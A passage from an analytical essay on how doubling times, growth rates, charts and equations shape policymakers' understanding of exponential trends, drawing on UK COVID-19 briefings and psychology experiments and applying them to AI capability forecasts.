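On 21 September, with cases rising again, Vallance showed a chart at a televised briefing. He said there had been roughly 3,000 cases a day in the middle of the month and that the epidemic was doubling about every seven days, according to the UK government's transcript, *Chief Scientific Advisor and Chief Medical Officer briefing on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). If that continued, which he called "quite a big if", there would be around 50,000 cases a day by mid-October and more than 200 deaths a day a month later. He also said the graph was "not a prediction".

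The presentation was a very good way to teach exponential growth because viewers could check the arithmetic themselves. Cases doubling every week would double four times between 15 September and 13 October, and 16 × 3,000 is 48,000, close to the chart's 49,000. Vallance went through some of the steps aloud, from 5,000 to 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000.

The seven-day doubling time had weaker support. On 16 September 2020, SPI-M-O estimated that infections in England were growing by 3% to 7% a day. It converted this to a doubling time of 10 to 20 days "in the recent past" (3% a day is closer to 23 days) and discussed the current rate separately. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, concluded that Vallance's figure came from the faster end of a range of estimates. From the same starting point, a 10-day doubling time gives 21,000 cases a day on 13 October, and a 20-day doubling time gives 7,900. The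 advisers had this range and could have drawn it, so showing a single line was a mistake in presentation.

Vallance had reason to look for more recent data. In another paper, SPI-M-O warned that its growth estimates could not fully reflect changes in transmission over the previous two to three weeks. At one doubling a week, an epidemic grows four- to eightfold in that time. Daily case counts are more up to date, but they also depend on how many people get tested.

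Oke, Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *Tracking UK Covid-19 cases*, compared the chart with the official counts and found that cases on 13 October were well short of 49,000. The day before the briefing, Heneghan had taken part in a meeting that Johnson held with scientists who dissented from the official advice. He was therefore not a neutral observer, but his views don't change the official count.

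Vallance's forecast depended on growth continuing "unabated", but by 13 October the government had tightened some rules and people may have become more careful. The forecast may have missed because growth slowed after 21 September, or because growth was never as fast as one doubling a week. The case count alone can't separate these explanations, a problem with any conditional forecast whose condition fails.

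The chart overestimated the growth in reported cases but underestimated how many deaths would follow from them. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020), pointed out that England and Wales were already registering almost 200 deaths a day in the last week of October, about two weeks earlier than the briefing had suggested. Vallance's figures imply one death a month later for every 250 reported cases. His curve reached about 13,000 cases a day at the end of September, which would mean about 50 deaths a day at the end of October. The real number was roughly four times that, perhaps because tests missed many infections.

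Vallance defended the chart as a way of thinking about how quickly things can change. That is a fair description of the chart, but he had also offered seven days as an estimate of the doubling time at that point, so a viewer could reasonably take the result as a forecast. A later technical report by the UK government acknowledges that short-term projections are sensitive to the initial growth rate and especially volatile when a wave is turning, but says they were particularly useful that autumn, as hospital admissions rose. A submission defending SAGE, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), argues more generally that the advice was as robust as the urgency and the data allowed, and that weighing it against other considerations was the politicians' job.

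### Four thousand deaths a day

On 31 October, Johnson announced a second lockdown in England. Before he spoke, Vallance and Whitty presented slides that included a modelled projection of up to 4,000 deaths a day if the government did nothing. Hallett explains that modellers had drafted reasonable worst-case scenarios that autumn, and that the government used them in its public case for the lockdown. Such a scenario describes the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures, rather than what will probably happen.

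Viewers needed the model's assumptions to reproduce this chart, whereas two numbers had been enough for September's. An outsider could only check it roughly. About 200 people a day were dying, so reaching 4,000 a day meant a 20-fold rise, or about 4.3 doublings. At the doubling times of 10 to 20 days that SPI-M-O had reported in September, unchecked growth would take six to twelve weeks to get there, so the figure was not absurd as a worst case.

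But the projections were out of date. Hansard's *Covid-19* (2020) records Lord Rooker's complaint in the House of Lords that the small print showed the information was from early October. Several more weeks of data existed by the day of the press conference, and a fresh run could have shown whether the epidemic was still following the scenario. Clarke thought the old projections had "muddied the waters" just when actual deaths were confirming September's warning.

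The Office for Statistics Regulation, which polices the use of official figures, responded on 5 November. *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of 'reasonable worst-case scenario'* (Osborne, 2020) reports that the regulator criticised the government for failing to release the data and assumptions behind the figure of 4,000 deaths, and that Vallance expressed regret if the handling of the data had caused public concern. The sources for the slides were published two days before the lockdown began. *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2020) was milder in tone and welcomed their publication, "albeit three days after the slides themselves".

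The UK Statistics Authority's *Office for Statistics Regulation calls for UK governments to provide more transparency* urged all the UK's governments, not just the one in London, to change how they presented COVID-19 data. Humpherson, the regulator's head, also told a parliamentary committee that he would raise any case of ministers using unpublished figures in public. Lord Bethell, a health minister, conceded in the Lords that the regulator was "100% right", according to Hansard's *Monday 9th November 2020* (2020), though he also said that press-conference slides and data were normally published at the time. Rooker, an opposition peer, suspected that a leak had forced the advisers to rush, which is plausible but was a guess.

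The numbers were a month out of date, and many people mistook a worst case for the expected outcome. Fixing both problems would have required newer inputs as well as clear labels and promptly published sources. Prompt publication would at least have let outsiders find the outdated inputs immediately, much as a volunteer found the bug in the *AI 2027* code.

The advisers seem to have lost some trust over the episode. One of the modellers' submissions to the Inquiry describes heavy criticism from the press and some politicians when reality did not match these "predictions". On 14 December, as ministers discussed stricter rules for London, Vallance complained in *Extracts from Sir Patrick Vallance's Notebooks* (2024) that Johnson was "peddling the narrative" that the graphs had been wrong last time and had collapsed under press scrutiny. If Johnson did say this, he was partly mistaken, because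 a scenario that assumes no action cannot come true once the government acts. The note is one line by an adviser who disagreed with him, and it doesn't show that the belief affected any decision.

### What ministers understood

On 22 July 2020, four months after the first lockdown began, Vallance wrote in his notes that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times" and "just couldn't get it". Hallett quotes this with other entries from that summer, including one in which Vallance wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand. Because Vallance wrote the notes at the time, they are better evidence than later recollections, but they are still one man's private impressions.

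In his most famous entry, written after a meeting about schools on 4 May, Vallance described the prime minister as "clearly bamboozled". AFP's *Boris Johnson bamboozled by Covid data, inquiry hears* includes the sentence just before it: "Models will not provide the answer." Vallance thought the problem was complicated and beyond the models, so some confusion was reasonable and the entry is weaker evidence than it looks.

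In his evidence to the Inquiry, Vallance said he did not think Johnson was uniquely unable to grasp these ideas, but that it was hard work to make sure he had understood a particular graph. According to City AM's *Boris Johnson was ‘bamboozled’ by Covid-19 data, Vallance tells inquiry*, he added that Johnson had given up science at 15 and would be the first to admit that it wasn't his forte. Johnson told the Inquiry that Vallance and Whitty "did an excellent job" of presenting the science in the way most useful to political decision-makers, which is compatible with Vallance's account because a listener can value a presentation without fully understanding it.

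Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, told the Inquiry that many other ministers also lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. Some leaders blamed their lack of access to the experts. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, set up a Scottish advisory group partly because she was concerned that she could not question SAGE's members directly. Michelle O'Neill, the deputy first minister of Northern Ireland, was still unsure years later whether her advisers had been giving her their own reading of SAGE's work or repeating the views of their British counterparts. But Hallett found no evidence that politicians in Northern Ireland had asked for the papers.

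Hallett's main criticism of how ministers used models is that they failed to distinguish forecasts, which estimate what will happen, from scenarios, which explore what would happen under stated conditions. The modellers on SPI-M-O had tried to prevent this. On 25 March 2020, they gave the government a worst case and an optimistic case, labelled "These are scenarios and not forecasts", and explained that nobody could meaningfully forecast the epidemic at that stage. Seven months later the government used a worst case to justify a lockdown, so a label in the original paper can evidently be lost by the time a number is presented at a press conference.

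Some of the trouble came from what ministers wanted. Matthew Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, said that politicians often asked questions far beyond the scope of any model. Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish group, found that stressing uncertainty conflicted with the government's usual preference for a single best prediction.

Advisers disagreed about how much uncertainty to pass on to ministers. SAGE gave them a consensus view, which the modeller Mark Woolhouse thought would steer them towards too narrow a set of options. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, replied in effect that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to follow, and so rely on one person. Hallett sides mostly with Van-Tam but wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and why. Whitty agreed that SAGE should have marked its statements as high or low confidence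 from the beginning.

Hallett also recommends a training module on core scientific and modelling concepts for ministers and officials. It would cost little, but it may have limited effect, since Vallance often had to explain the same concept many times. SPI-M-O had already written explanatory papers, and from January 2021 its co-chair frequently attended meetings of the government's COVID-19 taskforce to answer questions about models, but Hallett found that the gaps in understanding persisted.

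### Many causes for each decision

This evidence doesn't show whether a different format would have changed a decision, because ministers received doubling times, models, charts and spoken advice together, and the government did not record which of them influenced anyone. The order of events can sometimes rule out a cause. In *Extracts from Sir Patrick Vallance's Notebooks* (2025), the entry for 26 October records Johnson talking of "terrible, terrible numbers" and demanding action. That was five days before the press conference where the public saw the slide with 4,000 deaths, so the press conference can't explain his alarm, but Vallance doesn't say which numbers caused it.

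In September 2020, ministers also had economic advice to weigh when they considered a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown meant to interrupt the spread of the virus. Hallett describes a briefing paper that urged the chancellor to "push back strongly" and called the circuit breaker's economic effects catastrophic, without analysing the economic cost of not having one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the government then imposed weak restrictions in England despite warnings. A minister who fully understood a seven-day doubling time could still have made that choice after reading the chancellor's brief.

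Wales is the closest available comparison. Its government also drew on SAGE's advice, and its first minister, Mark Drakeford, presented a "firebreak" lockdown on 23 October, eight days before Johnson announced his. The shared advice would rule out its format as the explanation for this difference only if the two governments were otherwise alike. They had different governing parties, different powers to borrow and spend, and different local epidemics, and Wales had its own technical group to interpret SAGE's work for ministers.

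## Experiments on growth rates, doubling times and time gained

Experiments can separate the effects of different formats, which the British record can't, by giving randomly chosen groups the same facts in different forms. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments on exponential growth since the 1970s, and the pandemic prompted many more. The experiments in this section tested students or members of the public on the growth of infections, savings or plain numbers, not AI capabilities.

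### Models of the bias

The economists Stango and Zinman define exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review). People who linearize expect the same increase in every period. If a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 10% per period, it reaches 110, 121 and 133, but they expect 110, 120 and 130. The difference is small after three periods, but after thirty the true value is 1,745 and the linear guess is 400.

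Several formulas describe the size of the error. Let N be the starting value, r the growth rate per period and t the number of periods, so that the correct answer is N · (1 + r)^t. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria proposed that people answer as if the quantity were

α · N · (1 + r)^(βt)

where β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account and α scales the whole answer. Someone with α = β = 1 makes no error. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put β at about 0.20 for most people who extended a series of numbers and 0.04 for those who extended a graph. (Their version applies α at every step instead of once, which makes no difference when α is 1.) More history doesn't seem to help, as Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

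Stango and Zinman set α to 1, so that β alone measures the bias, and extended the model to loans with regular repayments. They found that Americans who made larger errors on a question about interest had more short-term debt relative to income and lower savings.

Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, objected that the older model has biased people underestimating growth even after one period, before anything has compounded. Three-quarters of their subjects got that case exactly right. In their own model, a person lets only part of the growth compound and adds the rest as simple interest:

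N · [(1 + αr)^t + (1 − α) · r · t]

In this formula α measures accuracy, from 0 for a fully linear answer to 1 for a correct one. Levy and Tasoff estimated α by asking a representative sample of the US population questions about investments. They paid subjects for correct answers and allowed them to use a calculator or ask a friend. About a third of subjects had an α of zero, the median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1. Accuracy was unrelated to education.

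The table applies these models to 974 infections growing by 26% a day for 30 days.

| Model | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Correct compounding | 999,000 |
| Wagenaar and Sagaria, or Stango and Zinman, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 | 3,900 |
| Levy and Tasoff, α = 0 | 8,600 |
| Levy and Tasoff, α = 0.6 | 78,000 |

It isn't safe to use a parameter from one paper in another paper's formula. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) describes Levy and Tasoff's model as a weighted average of the correct answer and the linear one. With α = 0.6, the weighted average is 603,000, nearly eight times what Levy and Tasoff's original formula predicts.

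### One epidemic in four formats

The figure of 974 infections comes from an experiment that compares doubling times directly with growth rates. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, questioned 459 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, while the country's schools and non-essential shops were closed. They excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering. The most common subjects were law, medicine and architecture, and the median age was 23. Schonger and Sele suggest that such people might one day hold elected office, which makes them a better stand-in for legislators than most student samples, though the students had no experience of government.

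Each student read about a country with 974 infections. Half learned that infections were growing by 26% a day and half that they were doubling every three days, which is almost the same speed. Public health measures would slow the growth to 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days. Within each half, some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated the time until the country reached a million cases. There were therefore four formats, with 111 to 116 students in each. Every student answered one question about the faster growth, one about the slower growth and one about the benefit of the measures. Schonger and Sele asked the students not to use calculators and paid each of them a flat 10 francs.

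The table gives the median answers, followed in brackets by the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

| Question | Correct answer | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, faster growth | 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slower growth | 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
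| Days to a million cases, faster growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to a million cases, slower growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

For the faster growth, giving students the doubling time raised their median estimate 17-fold. That estimate was still about a quarter of the correct number, and two-thirds of the students guessed too low.

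Students did worst when estimating how many cases the measures would prevent, which is the number a minister needs when deciding whether to act. Giving the doubling time raised the median estimate here too, but the share who underestimated fell by only 7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Poor intuition about exponential growth explains only part of this. The number of avoided cases is the number under faster growth minus the number under slower growth, and every student estimated both. Among students who were asked about avoided cases first, 66% of the growth-rate group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own two later estimates. Most had apparently not thought of avoided cases as the difference between the two totals.

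Students' answers were much more consistent when they estimated the number of cases with and without the policy before estimating how many cases it would avoid. Schonger and Sele calculated how closely the estimates of avoided cases tracked the difference between the other two estimates, with 1 meaning full agreement. Students who estimated avoided cases first scored 0.37 with growth rates and 0.14 with doubling times. Those who estimated them last scored 0.69 and 0.81. Each group had only 35 to 50 students, and a consistent answer can still be wrong, but the results suggest that an adviser should describe the future with and without the policy before discussing its benefit.

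### Why doubling times helped

The experiment's numbers made the calculation easier with doubling times than with growth rates. Thirty days is exactly ten doublings of three days, which multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a student could start from roughly 1,000 and double ten times to reach about a million. Multiplying by 1.26 thirty times is much harder to do mentally. The median answer of 256,000 is exactly 1,000 doubled eight times. Perhaps many students were doubling in their heads and stopped two steps early, though a single median can't establish that.

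The slower growth is a fairer test because 30 days is not a whole number of eight-day doublings, but 3.75. Doubling times still cut the share who underestimated from 65% to 41%. Some of this improvement may come from rounding. A student who treats 3.75 doublings as four gets 15,600, close to the doubling-time group's median of 15,000, and Schonger and Sele's measure counts only answers that are too low as biased. Even so, 15,000 is much closer to the correct 13,000 than the growth-rate group's 5,000, so convenient numbers can't explain the whole effect.

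Another possible reason is that a doubling time divides the month into fewer periods. In Levy and Tasoff's model, shorter periods cause larger errors because there is more compounding to neglect. The model predicts that a person whose α leads to an answer of 15,000 with a daily rate would answer about 21,000 if the same growth were described as a 100% increase every three days. The actual median was 256,000, so having fewer periods explains very little of the improvement. A more likely reason is that people can see from the word "doubles" which operation to perform, whereas with "grows by 26%" they have to work out that each day's increase is larger than the last.

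The results for the slower epidemic are probably the better guide to AI forecasts. A time horizon that doubles every seven months would take almost six years to double ten times. In 28 months it doubles four times, about as many as the slower epidemic does in 30 days, and people make smaller errors in either format over so few doublings.

Schonger and Sele's experiment compared two short formats, and the result favours doubling times over growth rates. It doesn't show whether a rule of thumb serves readers better than a formula, because nobody received a full epidemic model. The students also knew the starting value and could assume constant growth, two of the things a doubling time alone leaves out. The experiment covers only the first of the five tests of policy judgement, understanding the numbers.

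### Estimating time instead of cases

Students who estimated the time gained did far better than those who estimated the cases avoided. When growth was expressed in doubling times, all three of their median estimates were correct. When it was expressed as growth rates, 44% underestimated the time gained, compared with 94% who underestimated the cases avoided. Schonger and Sele conclude that officials should describe the benefit of a measure as time gained.

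Errors look smaller in days than in cases. Someone who expects 100,000 infections instead of a million is wrong by a factor of ten, but an epidemic that doubles every three days grows tenfold in about ten days. This can't be the whole explanation, though. In Stango and Zinman's model, the median answer of 15,000 cases implies a β of about 0.39. A person with that β should expect a million cases after 76 days, yet the median answer in days was 30, which is correct.

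The students may have been guessing in round numbers. With growth rates, their medians were 30, 90 and 60 days, or one, three and two months. A month is a natural guess for anyone unsure how long an epidemic takes, and here it happened to be right. The doubling-time group's medians of 30, 80 and 50 days look more like calculation. Going from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings at either speed, so the answers are 10 × 3 = 30 days, 10 × 8 = 80 days and the difference of 50 days. Asking about time thus made the awkward eight-day doubling easy to work with. A threshold of 700,000 cases would have been a harder test because reaching it doesn't take a whole number of doublings.

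A low share of underestimates can also hide overestimation. The growth-rate group's median estimate of the time gained was 60 days, a fifth too high. Exponential growth bias is the likely cause, because students who expect slow growth to take 90 days to reach a million, instead of the correct 80, will also overestimate the time gained by slowing it. The time format also had a much smaller advantage for the slower growth, where it reduced the share who underestimated by 11 to 13 percentage points, compared with 46 to 48 for the faster growth.

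Decades earlier, Timmers and Wagenaar had asked people when a shrinking quantity would reach a given level. They showed 35 students in Utrecht series of falling numbers for 1971 to 1975 and allowed 30 seconds for each problem. One group predicted the value in 1980, and the other predicted when the series would reach a stated level, for which the correct answer was always 1980. The best quarter of the first group gave correct predictions, and a typical β was 0.5 to 0.65, compared with about 0.2 in earlier work on rising numbers. The second group was more accurate still, and even the answers three-quarters of the way down its ranking were between 1980 and 1982.

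Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that a falling series starts with its largest changes, so readers see most of the movement before they have to predict anything. Some AI trends can be expressed as falling series. Instead of saying that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an adviser can say that a given level of performance will need a third of the computing power next year and a ninth the year after. But a falling number may also sound reassuring when it describes a growing risk, and the Utrecht experiment did not measure what people felt or chose.

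### Correcting the bias

Most of the Swiss students knew that people underestimate exponential growth. When Schonger and Sele asked how other participants had answered the question about faster growth, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group, among those who estimated cases, said that the others had guessed too low. Yet they made the same mistake themselves. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that the amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic was almost unrelated to how much it would help them, and that people strongly overestimate the accuracy of their own answers. A warning at the top of a briefing that growth is exponential may therefore achieve very little, because readers can agree with it and still trust their first guess.

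More evidence supports working through the growth step by step. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. Each had more than 500 participants, according to a news summary on the website Therapy Toronto.

In the first study, people guessed the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. People can therefore misjudge growth that has already happened.

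In the second study, one group first read a short warning that many people wrongly expect steady increases and that American cases were doubling every three days. This group recognized more of the curve in recent case growth and supported social distancing more strongly than a group that read nothing. The warning combined general advice with a doubling time, so its effect can't be attributed to either one alone.

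The third study is the most relevant to rules of thumb because everyone was told the doubling time. Participants received the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days later. Half gave a single answer. The others first wrote down an estimate for every third day, and their final estimates were 173% higher on average. This second group also showed more support for distancing and a lockdown. If the steps had made no difference, a gap in support this large would appear in only about 2% of such experiments. The arithmetic was easy, since 15 days is exactly five doublings, but people who didn't write out the steps still gave much lower estimates.

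In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated this study in November 2020 with 128 German students of political science. The students learned that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 three days later, then estimated the number for 9 April. Continued doubling gives 1.6 million. Those instructed to double the number every three days, with spaces to write the intermediate numbers, gave estimates 142% higher on average than those who got no help. Support for limits on social contact rose by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. Support for closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-time school attendance did not change detectably, perhaps because the sample was small or the students saw less connection between those measures and the spread of infection.

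Jäckle and Ettensperger also found that some participants in the American data had entered implausibly high numbers from the first step onwards. They suspect that 10% to 15% of the participants had not read the questions properly or had answered at random. Random answers here push the average up, so the 173% is less reliable than it looks. Their own result is less affected by this problem but harder to interpret, because only the helped group received an instruction to double. They acknowledge that this instruction, rather than the steps, may have produced the improvement.

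Neither study shows that people made better choices. Americans who supported a lockdown more after doubling a number five times were acting in line with the forecast, which has some value, but the forecast assumed that growth would continue. *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* raises this objection about Germany, where politicians and experts had warned of exponential growth. Before the first lockdown, a straight line explained 96% of the variation in daily new illnesses, and an exponential curve only 42%. Helping people with doubling corrects their arithmetic, but it can also make them more confident in an exponential curve that doesn't fit the data.

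### Linear and logarithmic charts

A logarithmic chart, such as METR's, shows growth at a constant percentage rate as a straight line, because equal distances up its axis represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on a linear chart. Many newspapers used logarithmic charts for the pandemic.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 Americans a chart of COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. About half saw a linear scale and half a logarithmic one. When asked which of two successive six-day periods had the larger increase in deaths, about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. These percentages, and those that follow, are converted from the paper's regression results. With an invented disease, which nobody could have read about in the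 news, the figures were 92% and 10%, the latter far worse than guessing. Many people evidently took the flattening of the logarithmic curve to mean that fewer people were dying, when it meant only that deaths were growing by a smaller percentage.

The linear group also made better predictions of total deaths a week later. About 41% of its members gave a number within the range Romano and colleagues had calculated as plausible, compared with 30% of the logarithmic group. More than half of each group gave numbers the researchers classed as unreasonable.

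The question about the larger increase suits a linear chart because it concerns amounts, while a question about the growth rate would suit a logarithmic one. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, logarithmic charts helped people predict where an exponential curve was heading, at least for growth rates of around 31%, and their predictions no longer depended on the range of numbers on the axis. Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and people extend straight lines well. The two experiments are compatible if a logarithmic chart helps readers continue a steady trend but misleads them about how much has changed. American deaths in mid-April no longer followed a steady exponential, so Romano and colleagues' subjects had no straight line to extend.

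An AI chart can create both effects in the same reader. If a time horizon goes from one hour to four and then to 16 over two equal periods, the two steps have the same height on a logarithmic scale, and a legislator can easily place the next point at 64 hours. But the same legislator might say that AI improved no more in the second period than in the first, even though the gain was 12 hours in the second and three in the first. A linear chart of METR's data has a different fault, because it flattens the early years into the axis and makes any recent growth look like a sudden jump. Romano and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even experts misread logarithmic graphs.

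The evidence that a chart's scale changes policy preferences is much weaker than the title of Romano and colleagues' paper suggests. When they compared their two groups without adjustment, they found no detectable difference in support for closing businesses, the preferred reopening date, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for them. Differences appeared only after they adjusted for people's other answers, including how worried they were and whether they had read the chart correctly. The chart may have influenced those answers, in which case adjusting for them could make it appear to affect policy preferences even if it didn't. The adjusted results were also inconsistent. People who saw the linear chart wanted businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer, yet supported closing them less strongly.

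In a Canadian experiment, Sevi and colleagues (2020) found that the choice between a logarithmic and a linear scale had no effect on support for confinement (*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*). Romano and colleagues cite another experiment that supports their own finding, so the question remains open. Charts may also do little to help people understand compounding in general. Levy and Tasoff found that a graph did not correct their subjects' errors about investments.

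### Months gained on an AI trend

The time format needs a starting value q0, a threshold q* and two doubling times, T1 for the present pace and T2 for a slower one. The time gained is

G = (T2 − T1) · log2(q*/q0)

A threshold of one month of human work (167 hours) is 3.4 doublings above METR's 16-hour limit. At four months per doubling, AI would reach it in 13.5 months. If a policy lengthened the doubling time to seven months, AI would reach it in 23.7 months, so the policy would gain about ten months.

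The equivalent of "cases avoided" would be the difference in the time horizon after a fixed period. After two years, the faster trend gives 1,024 hours and the slower one 172, so the policy would have avoided 852 hours of time horizon. Few legislators could use that number, but they could compare ten months with the 18-month wait for audits under Illinois' SB 315, or with the time a regulator needs to hire staff.

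The time gained depends heavily on the inputs. If the length of tasks AI can do is currently doubling every three months instead of four, slowing it to the same seven-month pace gains 13.5 months. If it is doubling every five months, the gain is under seven months. An adviser could honestly say "seven to 14 months" and state the assumption behind the range. Moving the threshold from a month of work to a year of 2,000 hours doubles the gain to 21 months, so an advocate could make a policy look twice as effective by choosing a more distant threshold. If progress levels off before AI can do month-long tasks, the policy gains nothing, because AI would not have reached the threshold even without it.

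None of the experiments described here tested this use of the format. In the Swiss study, people estimated the time themselves, whereas a briefing would normally state it. A legislator who reads "ten months" doesn't have to calculate anything, so the format's main advantage in the experiment might disappear. Its usefulness would then depend on whether the legislator understands that the ten months are conditional on the policy working, and does something useful with them. A country that delays its millionth infection can use the time to add hospital beds. It is less obvious what a legislature should have ready by the time AI can do a month's work, and ten extra months would be of little use to a legislature that hasn't decided this.

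## Experiments on what equations do to readers

The experiments on exponential growth gave readers a number in different formats, but not a full formula. An equation could harm a reader's judgement in two ways. Readers who can't check the mathematics may trust a text more because it contains some, or the mathematics may put them off, so that they stop reading or never use what they have read. Psychologists have studied the first effect in experiments on members of the public, while most of the evidence on the second comes from citation counts in scientific journals. None of the studies in this section involved AI forecasts or policymakers.

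### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and suspected that people in his new field were too much in awe of mathematics. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) on 200 American adults recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All said they had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and had read research reports.

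Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random. The added sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation, which he had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols did not correspond to anything in either abstract.

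Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the unchanged abstract from their rating of the altered one. Some people will prefer the paper on criminal records, but that preference raises the difference in one half of the sample and lowers it in the other, so it roughly cancels out. The table gives the average difference, with 95% intervals calculated from Eriksson's published averages and standard deviations.

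| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The overall effect is small, less than a quarter of a standard deviation. It is larger among people with degrees in the humanities, social science and education, and Eriksson found no sign of it among those trained in mathematics, science or technology. He also reports no effect among medical graduates, but his sample had only 16 of them, too few to tell. Experience in reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as large among people who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

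Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training can't evaluate the equation and so give it the benefit of the doubt. He did not test this explanation, and the groups may differ in other ways. He also had no version with a meaningless sentence in plain words, so any obscure technical sentence might have impressed people as much as the equation did. In an earlier study he cites, irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

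A third of the American local officials that Hatz and colleagues surveyed held graduate degrees, so some policymakers have a similar level of education to Eriksson's participants. But the participants spent only about five minutes on a task that had no consequences, and rating an abstract is very different from deciding whether to act on a forecast.

### Two bars and a chemical formula

Tal and Wansink, then at Cornell University, claimed in 2014 that simple charts and formulas make advertising more persuasive because readers associate them with science. In the first of their three experiments, participants read that a new drug had cut the share of people catching a cold from 87% to 47%. Of the 29 who also saw these figures in a bar chart, 28 believed the drug worked, compared with 21 of the 31 who saw only the text. A second experiment with a chart had a result in the same direction.

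In the third experiment, 57 people received a description of another drug, and half of them also saw its chemical formula, according to WGBH's *just seeing charts and graphs makes drug claims more credible* (2014). FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014) reports that those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, while the others expected 3.8. Few laypeople can tell from a chemical formula how long a drug lasts, so the formula's authority seems unearned.

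In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen considered a more innocent explanation for the chart results, that the chart helped people grasp the size of the drug's effect. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking participants, half an hour later, for a percentage that had appeared in the text, but that question tests memory more than understanding. Dragicevic and Jansen instead asked participants to imagine 20 people who would catch a cold without the drug, and to estimate how many would still catch it with the drug. With the figures from the first experiment, the answer is 20 × 47/87, or about 11.

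They ran four replications of the chart experiments with 623 participants in total. In the first, 87% of those who saw the chart believed that the drug worked, compared with 90% of those who didn't see it. None of the four showed that the chart was persuasive. In the last, which used Americans from the same online marketplace as the original, the chart made people more sceptical. Across all four, the chart probably improved understanding slightly, though the improvement was clear only in the first.

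The two sets of results differ most in the groups that saw no chart. These participants rated their belief in the drug at 4.7 out of 9 in the original second experiment and 6.5 in the replication. Tal and Wansink had only about 30 people in each group, so their no-chart group could have been unusually sceptical by chance. The original also warrants caution because Cornell concluded in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers.

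Dragicevic and Jansen did not repeat the chemical-formula experiment, and theirs is the only replication listed in *Blinded with science*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. The claim about charts now has more evidence against it than for it. The claim about formulas rests on one 57-person experiment with a chemical formula, which has no parameters and makes no predictions.

Eriksson's result is therefore the better evidence for unearned authority. His method also avoids the problem that Dragicevic and Jansen found, because a meaningless equation can't help anyone understand the research. A real forecasting formula can help readers understand a forecast, and those who trust the forecast more after seeing the formula may be right, since the forecaster has at least stated a method that others can check. The formula's authority is unearned only if readers would have given the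 same authority to any formula.

### Equations and citations in biology

The best-known evidence that equations drive readers away comes from ecology and evolution. *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* (Fawcett and Higginson, 2012) covers all 649 papers that three leading journals published in 1998. It compares the number of equations per page, counting only those set on their own lines, with the citations each paper had received by May 2011, excluding self-citations.

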